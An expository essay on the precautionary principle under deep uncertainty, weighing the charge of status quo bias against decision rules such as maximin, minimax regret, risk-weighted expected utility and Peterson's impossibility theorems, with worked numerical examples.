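# Precaution when outcomes are unknown and possibly catastrophic, and the charge of status quo bias

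## The argument, the charge and the terms they use

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective measures against a serious harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. The usual summary is "better safe than sorry." Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, traces the idea from the first international efforts to protect the environment in the 1970s, through German environmental policy in the 1980s, where it was called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, to the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro and European law. Regulators have since developed versions for chemicals, genetic modification, telecommunications, nanotechnology and climate change.

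Much of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Critics object that the principle is vague or unscientific, or that it would halt progress. Some also argue that people who call for precaution favour the status quo and mistake this preference for prudence.

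### The argument and the reply

Arguments for precaution come in many strengths. At full strength, applied to a new technology, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody knows what the outcomes of introducing the technology will be.
2. Some of the possible outcomes may be catastrophic.
3. So the people who decide should assume the worst.
4. So they should deal with every contingency before they go ahead.
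5. Until they have done that, they should not act.

The argument for precaution starts from a claim about the state of knowledge, that the outcomes are unknown and possibly terrible, and concludes that people should assume the worst. Because that conclusion is about how to choose, it does not follow without a rule of choice. The usual candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The demand to hold off also requires that somebody can list the contingencies and that holding off does not lead to anything comparably bad.

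Parts of this chain have well-known sources. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984) that people should heed the prophecy of doom more than the prophecy of bliss. He thought ethics needed this rule because the distant effects of human action are uncertain. Turner and Hartzell (2004) quote him in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* and complain, fairly, that he never said how much more people should heed it. The refusal to act appears almost word for word in the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the charter in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*: where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

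The reply accepts that the outcomes are unknown and then points out that the same holds for the alternative:

1. Doing without the technology also has unknown outcomes, and some of those may be catastrophic.
2. Anyone who assumes the worst about the technology, but not about doing without it, treats the present state as safe.
3. The argument for precaution contains no reason for treating it as safe.
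4. So the preference for the present state is unjustified, and its likely source is status quo bias.

In *Turning Behavioral Economics Around*, the economist David Friedman counts the precautionary principle and the campaign to slow or prevent global warming among the most striking examples of status quo bias.

The charge of status quo bias claims both that an argument tests only one of two options and that the person making it is biased. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A risk critic is someone who opposes or would slow a technology because of harms it might cause. She may believe that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good, so that harm from a new technology counts for more than harm from its absence. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this is a poor defence of precautionary regulation, because a government that enacts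 a regulation is also acting and may cause harm. But the critic still has a reason for treating the two harms differently, and showing that it is a bad reason is not enough to show that she is biased.

### What "unknown" can mean

The word "unknown" in the opening step covers several situations. The European Environment Agency says confusion over terms such as risk, uncertainty and ignorance is one obstacle to a shared understanding of the precautionary principle.

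Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense, for cases where people know the possible outcomes and have usable probabilities for them. A suspension bridge, an example that Turner and Hartzell take from the journalist Michael Pollan, comes close to this. Engineers can measure the weight the bridge will bear and estimate how likely traffic is to exceed it, so they can weigh each outcome by its probability and do not need to assume the worst.

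Deep uncertainty means that people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. For example, people can foresee that genetically modified salmon might escape from a fish farm, but Turner and Hartzell observe that in such cases it has been difficult to estimate how likely the environmental harm is or how severe it would be. The precautionary argument is most natural under deep uncertainty, because people know which outcomes to guard against but can't weigh them by probability.

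Other outcomes are unlisted, meaning that nobody has thought of them. Chlorofluorocarbons were once common in refrigerators and spray cans but turned out to destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Stirling stresses that such episodes involved more than over-optimistic calculation, because the mechanism and the outcome were themselves unexpected and a risk assessor had nothing to calculate with. He calls this condition ignorance, and adds that surprises can be pleasant as well as nasty. Ignorance complicates the demand to deal with every contingency, because nobody can prepare a specific answer to an unlisted danger, and a decision to do without a technology may also have unlisted outcomes.

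Technologies usually have a mixture of effects, some better understood than others. A new pesticide might have a measured toxicity in rats (close to risk), a possible effect on wild bees that no one can yet quantify, and another effect that no one will think of for twenty years.

### Weak and strong versions

Most official statements of the principle require less than the five steps do. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". It bars states from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

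This wording rules out only one excuse for delay, scientific uncertainty. A government breaches it by putting off a measure on the ground that the science is unsettled, but not by putting off the same measure because it would rather spend the money elsewhere. Turner and Hartzell conclude that a person who takes no precautions at all complies fully, provided that he does not cite scientific uncertainty to justify himself.

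The other much-quoted text came out of a January 1998 meeting of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The statement calls for measures against any threat of harm, serious or not, and has no condition about cost. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Opponents often read this as requiring proof of absolute safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception and takes the idea to be that proponents must show safety up to some threshold before they may proceed.

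Even the Wingspread statement does not require inaction. Turner and Hartzell point out that a precautionary measure might mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely or smaller, or arranging in advance to repair it. Stirling adds licensing, monitoring, labelling and liability rules. Applying the statement also involves examining the full range of alternatives, "including no action", which at least gives people a reason to ask what would be lost by doing without the activity. Stirling goes further and calls it illegitimate to impose precaution on some options while exempting business as usual. A risk critic who follows that advice has not simply assumed that the present state is safe, so the charge of status quo bias needs further argument to apply to her.

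Philosophers commonly call the Rio wording weak and the Wingspread wording strong. Steel reports the standard objection that weak versions are true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while strong versions are incoherent, since precautions carry dangers of their own. The charge of triviality seems overstated, because people have used the lack of final proof to argue against regulation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites historical case studies of this. Steel also reads the weak version as a constraint on decision methods. If a method needs numerical probabilities and none exist, governments should not rely on it in a way that leaves them doing nothing about a serious threat.

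The weak and strong versions share a structure, which the philosopher Neil Manson set out in 2002. Each has a harm to avoid, a level of evidence that the harm might occur, and a remedy. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) combines these into a rule that if an outcome is damaging enough and plausible enough, we should take the remedy. The versions discussed so far fill in the three parts as follows.

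| Version | Harm | Level of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |
| United Nations, Rio (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
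| The five-step argument | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Do not act until every contingency has an answer |

All three parts come in degrees, as Hopster notes, so two people can both endorse "the precautionary principle" and agree on very little. One may want a warning label once toxicologists have found preliminary evidence of harm, while the other wants a ban based only on a scenario. The five-step argument combines the lowest possible standard of evidence with the most severe remedy. An objection to that combination does not refute most others, and defenders of the principle generally add an evidence threshold, which is the minimum evidence of a feared harm required before precaution applies.

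### What the charge of bias alleges

Friedman describes status quo bias as a tendency to give potential losses too much weight relative to potential gains. Psychologists call that tendency loss aversion, and it is better seen as one cause of the bias than as the bias itself. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define status quo bias more strictly, as an inappropriate or irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

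Status quo bias means favouring an arrangement because it is the existing one. Someone who examines an existing arrangement, finds it better than the proposed replacement and says why is not showing the bias, even if she is wrong, because her preference rests on the merits she sees in it.

The word "inappropriate" distinguishes a mistaken preference from a mere liking. A student who has just received a mug may refuse to swap it for chocolate because she has grown fond of it. This is not a mistake, since the mug now gives her more pleasure. Bostrom and Ord set such cases aside and consider judgements that one option is better than another. Someone judging what would be good for everybody cannot defend her judgement by citing her own tastes. People's feelings about a change count among its consequences, but she can misjudge those too.

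The term "status quo" is also ambiguous. It can mean the present state of things or what will happen if nobody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord describe an imaginary case in which the two meanings differ. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doing nothing would change the present state for the worse, while a gene therapy that raises intelligence by the same amount would preserve it. Many years later, the poison is about to vanish. Doing nothing will now make people cleverer, and preserving the present state would require a deliberate step, such as pouring more poison into the water.

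Climate change is a real case of the same split. Cutting emissions is an intervention meant to keep the climate near its present state. When Friedman accuses climate campaigners of status quo bias, he must mean that they overvalue the present climate, because they plainly oppose letting things continue on their current course. With a new technology, the course without intervention depends on whose intervention one means. If companies are already building the technology, it will arrive unless the government intervenes, so a risk critic who wants a ban is asking for a departure from that course. Hopster remarks that "action" and "inaction" are largely a matter of framing here, since one can describe emitting carbon dioxide as a reckless experiment, so that precaution means stopping it.

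So anyone who accuses a risk critic of status quo bias should say which status quo the critic is supposed to favour. A preference for not intervening may instead come from omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm that results from not acting to a smaller harm that results from acting. Bostrom and Ord note that omission bias may explain some findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias.

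### Why new technologies attract both arguments

This dispute arises over technologies that nobody has yet used at scale, so there is little or no record to consult. It does not arise over the load on a suspension bridge, because measurements can settle most of the disagreement there. Bostrom and Ord describe a "double epistemic predicament", using the example of a medically safe method of raising human intelligence. People cannot predict its long-run social effects, and even if they could, they might not be able to tell whether those effects were good on balance. Bostrom and Ord say the same is true of marriages and major social reforms. In all these cases, people fall back on intuition because there is no rigorous method.

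The charge of status quo bias is initially plausible because bias can affect intuition unnoticed. Bostrom and Ord suspect that the dangers of enhanced intelligence are easier to picture vividly than the benefits. If so, the examples a person imagines will be skewed towards the dangers. The risk critic can answer with a charge of bias too. In the passage that Turner and Hartzell quote, Pollan argued that analysts leave whatever they cannot quantify out of their equations, so technologies go forward because no measurable harm has been proven. On his account, ordinary risk analysis already favours new technologies, and precaution corrects for this.

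Bostrom and Ord accept that opponents of enhancement could in turn accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. Because both sides can make this kind of accusation equally easily, it can't settle the dispute, so Bostrom and Ord propose a check called the reversal test. Under this test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad should explain why its present value is best.

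## Assuming the worst: the maximin rule and its rivals

The argument for precaution depends on its third step, that people who do not know the outcomes should assume the worst. If this is a sound way to choose, a risk critic can reach her conclusion without any bias towards the status quo. Otherwise, she needs some other support, and the charge of bias becomes easier to defend. Maximin is the obvious way to make the step precise, and its main rivals are minimax regret and expected value.

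### Three rules applied to one choice

Suppose a government must decide whether to adopt a new technology. The technology is either benign or harmful, and nobody knows which. The numbers measure how good each outcome is, counting everything that matters.

| | Technology is benign | Technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 100 | −50 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

A government that follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. Adopting could lead to −50, while holding back cannot lead to anything below 0, so the government holds back.

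Under minimax regret, the government instead chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same situation. If the technology is benign, holding back has a regret of 100, because the government gets nothing when it could have had 100. If the technology is harmful, adopting has a regret of 50. Adopting has the smaller largest regret, so the government adopts.

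Calculating expected value requires a probability. If p is the probability that the technology is harmful, the expected value of adopting it is 100(1 − p) − 50p, or 100 − 150p. This is positive whenever p is below 2/3, so a government that maximises expected value adopts even if harm is somewhat more likely than not.

If the harm is catastrophic, with a payoff of −1,000 instead of −50, maximin still leads to holding back. Minimax regret now does too, because the largest regret of adopting rises to 1,000 while that of holding back stays at 100. Adopting has an expected value of 100 − 1,100p, which is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

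The technology brings a gain of G if it is benign and a loss of L if it is harmful. Someone who follows maximin holds back however large G is and however small L is. Someone who follows minimax regret adopts the technology if G is larger than L. Someone who maximises expected value adopts it if p, the probability of harm, is below G/(G + L). If p is one half, that also means adopting when G is larger than L, so in this table minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value with harm and benefit equally likely. People who use minimax regret don't have to state a probability, but they choose as if it were 50%. That is a poor guess for a far-fetched harm, which is one reason worst-case rules need an evidence threshold.

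Minimax regret also makes the choice depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose that, in the earlier case with a harm of 50, the government has a third option, investing in a rival product that earns 80 if the technology proves harmful and loses 200 if it proves benign. No follower of minimax regret will invest, because the largest regret of doing so is 300. But adding the option raises the largest regret of adopting from 50 to 130, while that of holding back stays at 100, so the government now holds back instead of adopting. This violates Property α, which requires that an acceptable option stay acceptable when other options are removed. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls this requirement perhaps the most central in the theory of choice.

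All of these results also depend on the row of zeros. Holding back is scored 0 whatever happens, and this builds in the assumption that doing without the technology is safe. If doing without it could also end in catastrophe, maximin might lead to adoption or to a tie. Maximin itself contains no preference for the status quo, whether that means the present state or the course without intervention, so any such preference comes from the person who fills in the table.

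### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions even when the table is filled in fairly. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. The worst outcome of staying is a dull job and the worst outcome of going is death, so by maximin you should stay. Harsanyi thought this was plainly wrong. The answer is the same however safe the flight is and however good the Chicago job is.

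The example relies on two features that a defender of maximin can question. The first is that it includes no fatal outcomes in New York. A person can also die crossing a street there, and if we include that risk, the worst outcomes are equal and maximin no longer favours staying. But this reply does little to help maximin, since a rule that gives no answer whenever both options could kill somebody would rarely be useful.

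More importantly, the chance of a crash is known to be tiny. This is a choice under risk, where people have usable probabilities, and few defenders of maximin want to apply it there. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* points out that the philosopher John Rawls, whom Harsanyi was attacking, rejected maximin as a general rule for choice under risk. If the only way to Chicago were an untested aircraft whose chance of crashing nobody could estimate, staying in New York would look far less absurd.

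So the crash example refutes maximin as a rule for every choice but leaves open whether it is reasonable under deep uncertainty. Harsanyi's other complaint, that the rule ignores the size of the gain, applies there too. If the 100 in the table were a million, a follower of maximin would still hold back to avoid a possible loss of 50. Lacking probabilities doesn't seem a good enough reason to ignore that difference.

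### Rawls's conditions

Rawls had used maximin for one unusual choice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, stress that Rawls thought maximin was often irrational and defended it only because of the special features of this choice. In a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took over those features as conditions for precaution. On his account, it is reasonable to follow maximin when:

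1. the people choosing have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the safe option guarantees;
3. the other options have outcomes they could not accept;
4. the threatened outcomes are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

This answers Harsanyi's objection. His example of the flight to Chicago fails two conditions for using maximin, because people know roughly how safe flying is and the better job is worth a great deal to the person who wants it.

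The condition about small gains is the most important. Suppose the technology could cause a loss of 1,000 but would otherwise bring a gain of only 1. Expected value then favours adoption only if the probability of harm is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore reject it too, unless she could show that the harm was extremely unlikely. Gardiner's conditions make maximin look reasonable by confining it to cases where it seldom disagrees with expected value. In those cases, maximin has the advantage that people can apply it without knowing the probability.

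A new propellant for spray cans might meet this condition, if the old one works almost as well. A vaccine against a common fatal disease, a crop that survives drought or a cheap source of clean energy would not. People usually argue most about technologies with large promised benefits, because few people would mind giving up the others. Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, accepts that Gardiner's version avoids the paradox in which precautions are themselves too dangerous to take. But he objects that it fits a much narrower range of cases than advocates of strong precaution usually want it to cover.

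Clarke's objection seems right against anyone who wants maximin to govern new technologies in general. But Gardiner's rule may apply more widely than a list of promised benefits suggests, because only the gain over the best safe alternative counts. A pesticide that protects a harvest from ruin brings a small gain if an older, well-studied pesticide would protect it almost as well. So a risk critic who wants to use the rule should name the alternative and show that it is nearly as good.

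Anyone who defends precaution with the maximin rule must also show that the guaranteed minimum is tolerable. In Rawls's thought experiment, a person could accept the worst position under the safe option. A patient with a fatal disease has no tolerable minimum if she refuses an experimental drug. The same technology can therefore meet Gardiner's conditions for one group and fail them for another. This problem did not arise for Rawls, because everyone in his thought experiment faces the same choice.

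Philosophers disagree about whether the conditions for maximin are met even in the case of climate change, which Gardiner treated as a paradigm. Henry Shue has argued that ambitious cuts in emissions have acceptable costs for people living today, while weak cuts expose future people to a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. Steigleder and colleagues reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build one in time, and that some of the measures may themselves be dangerous. In their view, the appeal to maximin looks simple only because it assumes that the safe option is cheap and available. They conclude that someone has to compare the dangers of ambitious cuts with those of weak ones, not that governments should do less about the climate.

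Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, objects to the search for a single rule. She describes the precautions that navigators take at different stages, from noticing a problem to resolving it, and argues that no one formula covers them. This is a fair warning against treating maximin as the meaning of precaution, but it does not help a government that has to approve or reject a technology and needs some way to choose.

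Gardiner's conditions, where they hold, can answer the charge of status quo bias. The charge was that the precautionary argument contained no reason for treating the present state as safe. A critic of the technology gives such a reason if she shows that the minimum is secure and tolerable and that the technology would add little to it, but the charge still stands if she only assumes these things.

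### Two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight

Maximin gives all the weight to the worst outcome, while milder rules give it only some extra weight. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving it extra weight, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. These lead people to behave differently as they learn more about a technology.

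Ambiguity aversion is a response to missing probabilities. Someone who cannot settle on one probability may still be able to settle on a range, and if she is averse to ambiguity, she leans towards the unfavourable end of it. A common formula for this, which Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, sets out under the name α-maximin, is:

value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

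The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the more hopeful end of the range. A person whose α is below one half is ambiguity-averse.

Suppose experts put the probability of harm from the technology with a possible loss of 1,000 between 1% and 15%. Adopting it has an expected value of 89 if the probability is 1% and −65 if it is 15%. A person with an α of one half values adoption at 12 and adopts the technology. With an α of one quarter, she values it at −26.5 and does not adopt it. With an α of 0, she considers only the −65. Stewart notes that this extreme version, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), becomes ordinary maximin when people cannot rule out any probabilities.

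An ambiguity-averse person need not assume the worst, even in complete ignorance. In the original table, with a possible loss of 50, the expected value of adopting ranges from −50 to 100 if the harm could have any probability. The formula gives adopting a positive value whenever α is above one third. So a mildly ambiguity-averse person, with an α of 0.4, adopts even though she has no idea how likely the harm is.

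Risk avoidance applies even when the probabilities are known. A risk-avoidant person cares more about how things go if they go badly than about how they go if they go well. For a choice with two outcomes, Buchak's formula, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility, is:

value = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here q is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function that turns this probability into a weight. If r(q) equals q, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(q) equals q², the better outcome gets a weight smaller than its probability. When there are more than two outcomes, the person starts from the worst one and adds each improvement in turn, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

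Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates this with a choice of career. Music school offers a 10% chance of a life worth 10 and otherwise nothing, while law school offers a 99% chance of a life worth 1 and otherwise nothing. Their expected values are almost the same, 1 for music and 0.99 for law. With r(q) = q², music is worth 0.1 and law about 0.98. Buchak regards both choices as reasonable, because people may differ in how much security they want. But she sets limits, and choosing law would be unreasonable if music had a 98% chance of success. Maximin falls outside those limits, since a person who follows it gives no weight to any gain that is less than certain.

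The two attitudes lead to different choices when research settles the probability. Suppose scientists narrow the range of 1% to 15% to a single figure of 5%. Adopting the technology now has an expected value of 45. An ambiguity-averse person adopts it because no ambiguity remains. A risk-avoidant person who uses r(q) = q² values adoption at −1,000 + 0.9025 × 1,100, which is −7.25, so she still declines. She would adopt this technology only if the probability of harm were below about 4.7%, roughly half the cut-off for someone who maximizes expected value.

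Buchak thinks risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. That seems right for people who worry most about how terrible the outcome would be. If they objected only to the missing probabilities, learning that the chance of catastrophe was 5% should reassure them, but many would be alarmed. Basing the principle on risk avoidance does mean giving up the idea that precaution is mainly about scientific uncertainty, which is how most official statements present it.

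Buchak offers a reason for governments to avoid risk on behalf of other people. She proposes that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should presume that they would give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. Applied to the climate, this supports accepting very costly limits on human activity even if the probability of disaster is fairly small. Unlike strong versions of the precautionary principle, her proposal still counts those costs. Its weak point is the presumption, since someone who forgoes a large benefit because of another person's caution may also have a complaint.

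The difference between a cautious and a neutral attitude to risk shrinks when people face the same kind of gamble many times. Buchak compares a coin toss that pays ten dollars or nothing with a sure four dollars. People may reasonably differ over a single toss, but nearly everyone should take the tosses over a long series, because they will almost certainly average close to five dollars. A regulator who approves hundreds of products with small possible harms likewise has little reason for extra caution, but averaging doesn't help with a catastrophe that would end the series.

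Neither attitude automatically favours the status quo, meaning what happens without intervention. When Buchak applies the formulas to charitable giving, she first assumes that the status quo is "flat" (free of risk and ambiguity) and then drops the assumption. If a disease may already be spreading, a risk-avoidant donor has reason to pay for vitamins that would work against it, because they serve as insurance. A technology can also serve as insurance. Buchak remarks that many people may treat the status quo as flat even when it isn't. A person who does this will count the dangers that a technology adds but miss the ones it removes, so her preference for safety will push her towards the wrong option.

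### Is it consistent to put catastrophe first?

Risk avoidance still allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a possible catastrophe. Many advocates of precaution want a stricter rule, under which people reduce the chance of catastrophe first and consider everything else afterwards. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) uses two impossibility theorems to argue that no such rule can guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He claims that the rule conflicts with other principles that any sensible chooser should accept. The rule does not contradict itself, as Boyer-Kassem (2017) points out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

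His first theorem concerns a simple form of the rule. Call an outcome fatal if it is worse than some cut-off. If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other. If the two acts are equally likely to have one, treat them as tied. Stewart proves a more general version of the theorem, and an invented case shows how it works. Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a chemical plant:

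| | No accident | Accident kills 1,000 | Accident kills 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Design B | 96% | 1% | 3% |

Both kinds of accident count as fatal, so each design has a 4% chance of a fatal outcome, and under the rule the city should treat the designs as tied. But design A is plainly better, because it is design B with the two likelihoods swapped so that the smaller disaster is the more likely one. Under Peterson's other principle, covariance, such a swap makes an act better. The city cannot both treat the designs as tied and choose only A.

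Stewart shows that the clash follows from very few assumptions. The proof requires only that one accident be more likely than the other; the percentages just make the example easier to read. Other events in the problem may have likelihoods that nobody can compare, so the theorem covers deep uncertainty. People need only be able to mark some options in any set as acceptable. They don't have to rank them all from best to worst, so the theorem also allows for values that have no common measure.

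The result is less damaging than it sounds because it depends on the tie clause, which treats two acts as tied whenever their total chances of a fatal outcome are equal. An advocate of precaution has no obvious reason to accept that clause. She can say that when those chances are equal, the city should compare how bad the outcomes are. Stewart concedes in a footnote that a proponent might reject the clause in this way. Without the clause, the conflict disappears, because when probabilities are available she can choose the act with the lowest total chance of a fatal outcome and then settle ties by expected value. This leads her to design A, as covariance requires.

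The remaining rule is consistent but still hard to accept. Suppose a third design has a 4.1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and no chance of anything worse. The city would have to reject it in favour of design B, which has a 3% chance of a million deaths, because B's total chance of a fatal outcome is slightly lower. Without the tie clause, severity counts only when the totals are exactly equal. Boyer-Kassem sensibly concludes that a good precautionary rule should take account of both the likelihood and the severity of several fatal outcomes at once.

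Peterson's second theorem uses a weaker rule with no tie clause, so it cannot be escaped in this way. The rule requires people to reject an act if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. Peterson set this rule against what he called an Archimedean condition, which holds that a better chance of a good outcome can always make up for some increase in the chance of a fatal one.

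Boyer-Kassem has three objections:

- **The list of outcomes.** Peterson's framework requires people to know the possible outcomes of each act. Many advocates think precaution matters most for unlisted outcomes, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.
- **Trade-offs.** The Archimedean condition presupposes that fatal and non-fatal outcomes can be weighed against each other, which is what a believer in strict precaution denies. He adds that weighing deaths against money, or one region's losses against another's gains, may be unfair in any case.
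- **Several ways to die.** As he reads it, Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act and ignores the others.

He supports the last objection with the example of a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose one repair plan kills the team in a single situation, which has a probability of 20%. Another plan kills the team in five different situations, each with a probability of about 10%. The first plan is safer, since its total chance of death is 20% and the second plan's is about 50%. But a manager who looks only at the most likely fatal situation under each plan will compare 20% with 10% and choose the more dangerous plan.

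Although Stewart does not discuss this counterexample, his version of the rule avoids it. He counts the likelihood of an outcome across all the situations that produce it, so the comparison is 20% against 50%. If the five situations had different fatal outcomes, his rule would not apply, because it covers only acts with a single fatal outcome each.

Stewart answers the objection about unlisted outcomes by saying that the list may be provisional and vague, but that precaution has no interesting application without some description of what people are guarding against. This is persuasive for a rule that compares acts by their chance of catastrophe, because there is nothing to compare if neither act has a known fatal outcome. It does not apply to precaution understood as advice to monitor, to experiment on a small scale or to keep decisions reversible, and Stewart takes no position on that view.

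Stewart's main answer concerns trade-offs. Peterson had replied to Boyer-Kassem by sketching a way to restate the theorem without assuming that all values are comparable, but Boyer-Kassem doubted it could be done. Stewart does it by weakening the Archimedean condition as far as possible. His version requires only one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes, where the act that is sufficiently more likely to be fatal is still acceptable. That act can be acceptable even if it is neither better than the other nor equally good, because the two may be incomparable and a person may choose either. Steel had complained that nobody can say, except arbitrarily, which gain would exactly offset a greater chance of catastrophe, but Stewart's condition doesn't require an exact offset.

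In this form, Stewart's condition directly contradicts the weak precautionary rule. The rule forbids choosing the more dangerous act in every pair of a certain kind, and the condition says that choosing it is permissible in at least one such pair. The theorem is therefore only as strong as the case for that exception. Surgery seems to provide an example. Suppose one operation has a 1% chance of killing the patient and a 20% chance of curing her, while another has a 3% chance of killing her and a 90% chance of curing her. Most people would say that she may choose the second. If death counts as the fatal outcome and a difference of two percentage points is large enough for the rule to apply, anyone who agrees has accepted Stewart's condition and must give up the rule.

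An advocate of precaution can reply that she meant the rule only for catastrophes that affect whole societies, not for a single patient. For those catastrophes, she may deny that any benefit could justify a larger chance of disaster. This position is consistent, so "incoherent" is too strong. But she then has to hold that no cure or escape from poverty, however large, could justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe once that chance is no longer negligible. Boyer-Kassem is right that nobody can refute her by assuming the opposite. Stewart shows how little trading-off she has to permit before her rule fails.

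Stewart suggests a compromise that uses expected value first and worst cases second. People keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one probability they cannot rule out. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. For the technology with a possible loss of 1,000 and a probability of harm between 1% and 15%, adopting is best at 1% and holding back is best at 15%. Both options therefore remain, and the government holds back because that option has the higher lowest expected value. If research narrows the range to between 1% and 5%, holding back is no longer best at any probability, and the government adopts the technology.

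The order of the two stages can change the decision. Suppose a government can build one of two energy sources, or neither. One source will work and the other will fail, but nobody has any idea which. Building the right one gains 100, building the wrong one loses 100, and building neither loses 10. A government that compares only worst cases builds neither. Stewart's compromise rules that option out, because at every probability one of the two sources has an expected value of at least 0. The government would have to risk losing 100 to avoid a certain loss of 10, and a cautious person could reasonably refuse.

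Paul Bartha and several co-authors reverse the stages, so that people avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected value. Stewart expects this to appeal more to committed supporters of precaution. He also reports an objection to both orders, that a vast gain in either safety or expected value should be worth some loss of the other. Buchak's risk-weighted formula allows both trade-offs, but people need probabilities, or at least a range of them, to use it.

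## Which possible catastrophes count, including those nobody has listed

Every rule in the previous section compares options by their possible outcomes, so someone has to decide which outcomes to include. If any imaginable catastrophe counts, anyone following maximin must reject almost every technology. Gardiner tried to prevent this by requiring that the threatened outcomes be realistic, but that leaves open how much evidence makes an outcome realistic. Unlisted outcomes raise a different problem, because nobody can have evidence for a particular outcome that nobody has thought of.

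### The evidence threshold

Almost any action could end in disaster. The philosopher Christian Munthe points out that if this were enough to trigger precaution, even the most trivial one would fall under the precautionary principle. Serious versions of the principle therefore include an evidence threshold, which Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster finds that scholars agree on the need for a threshold, even though they dispute much else about the principle.

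The more common name is the de minimis requirement, after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (2014) credits the US Food and Drug Administration with bringing the idea into risk regulation in the 1980s. The agency argued that many substances can in principle cause cancer, but that some are so unlikely to do so in the quantities people use that regulators should ignore them. One of Carter and Peterson's examples is a food additive with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion.

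Most feared harms from new technologies don't come with a number like that. A classification from the literature on genetically modified crops, quoted by Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, sorts them by the kind of support they have:

- **Probabilistic risks** have support from both theory and observation. A US advisory panel rejected StarLink maize because its added protein resisted digestion, a warning sign for allergies.
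- **Hypothetical risks** follow from accepted theory, but nobody has the data to estimate their probability. An example is the possibility that genes for antibiotic resistance could pass from a crop to bacteria in the human gut.
- **Speculative risks** have neither a credible hypothesis nor any observation behind them.

The natural place for the threshold is between the hypothetical and the speculative. Beyleveld and Brownsword are more permissive. They argue that under "extreme uncertainty", when regulators can say only that the probability of harm is above 0 and below 1, regulators may rationally act against the harm if they judge it worse than losing the technology's benefits. But regulators could say the same about the probability of nearly any invented harm, and if they compared only how bad the outcomes were, they would give priority to whichever story described the worst one. Hopster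 raises a related objection to versions of the principle that apply only where there are no probabilities at all. He argues that anyone who can call an outcome realistic has some evidence for it, and could express that evidence as at least a rough probability.

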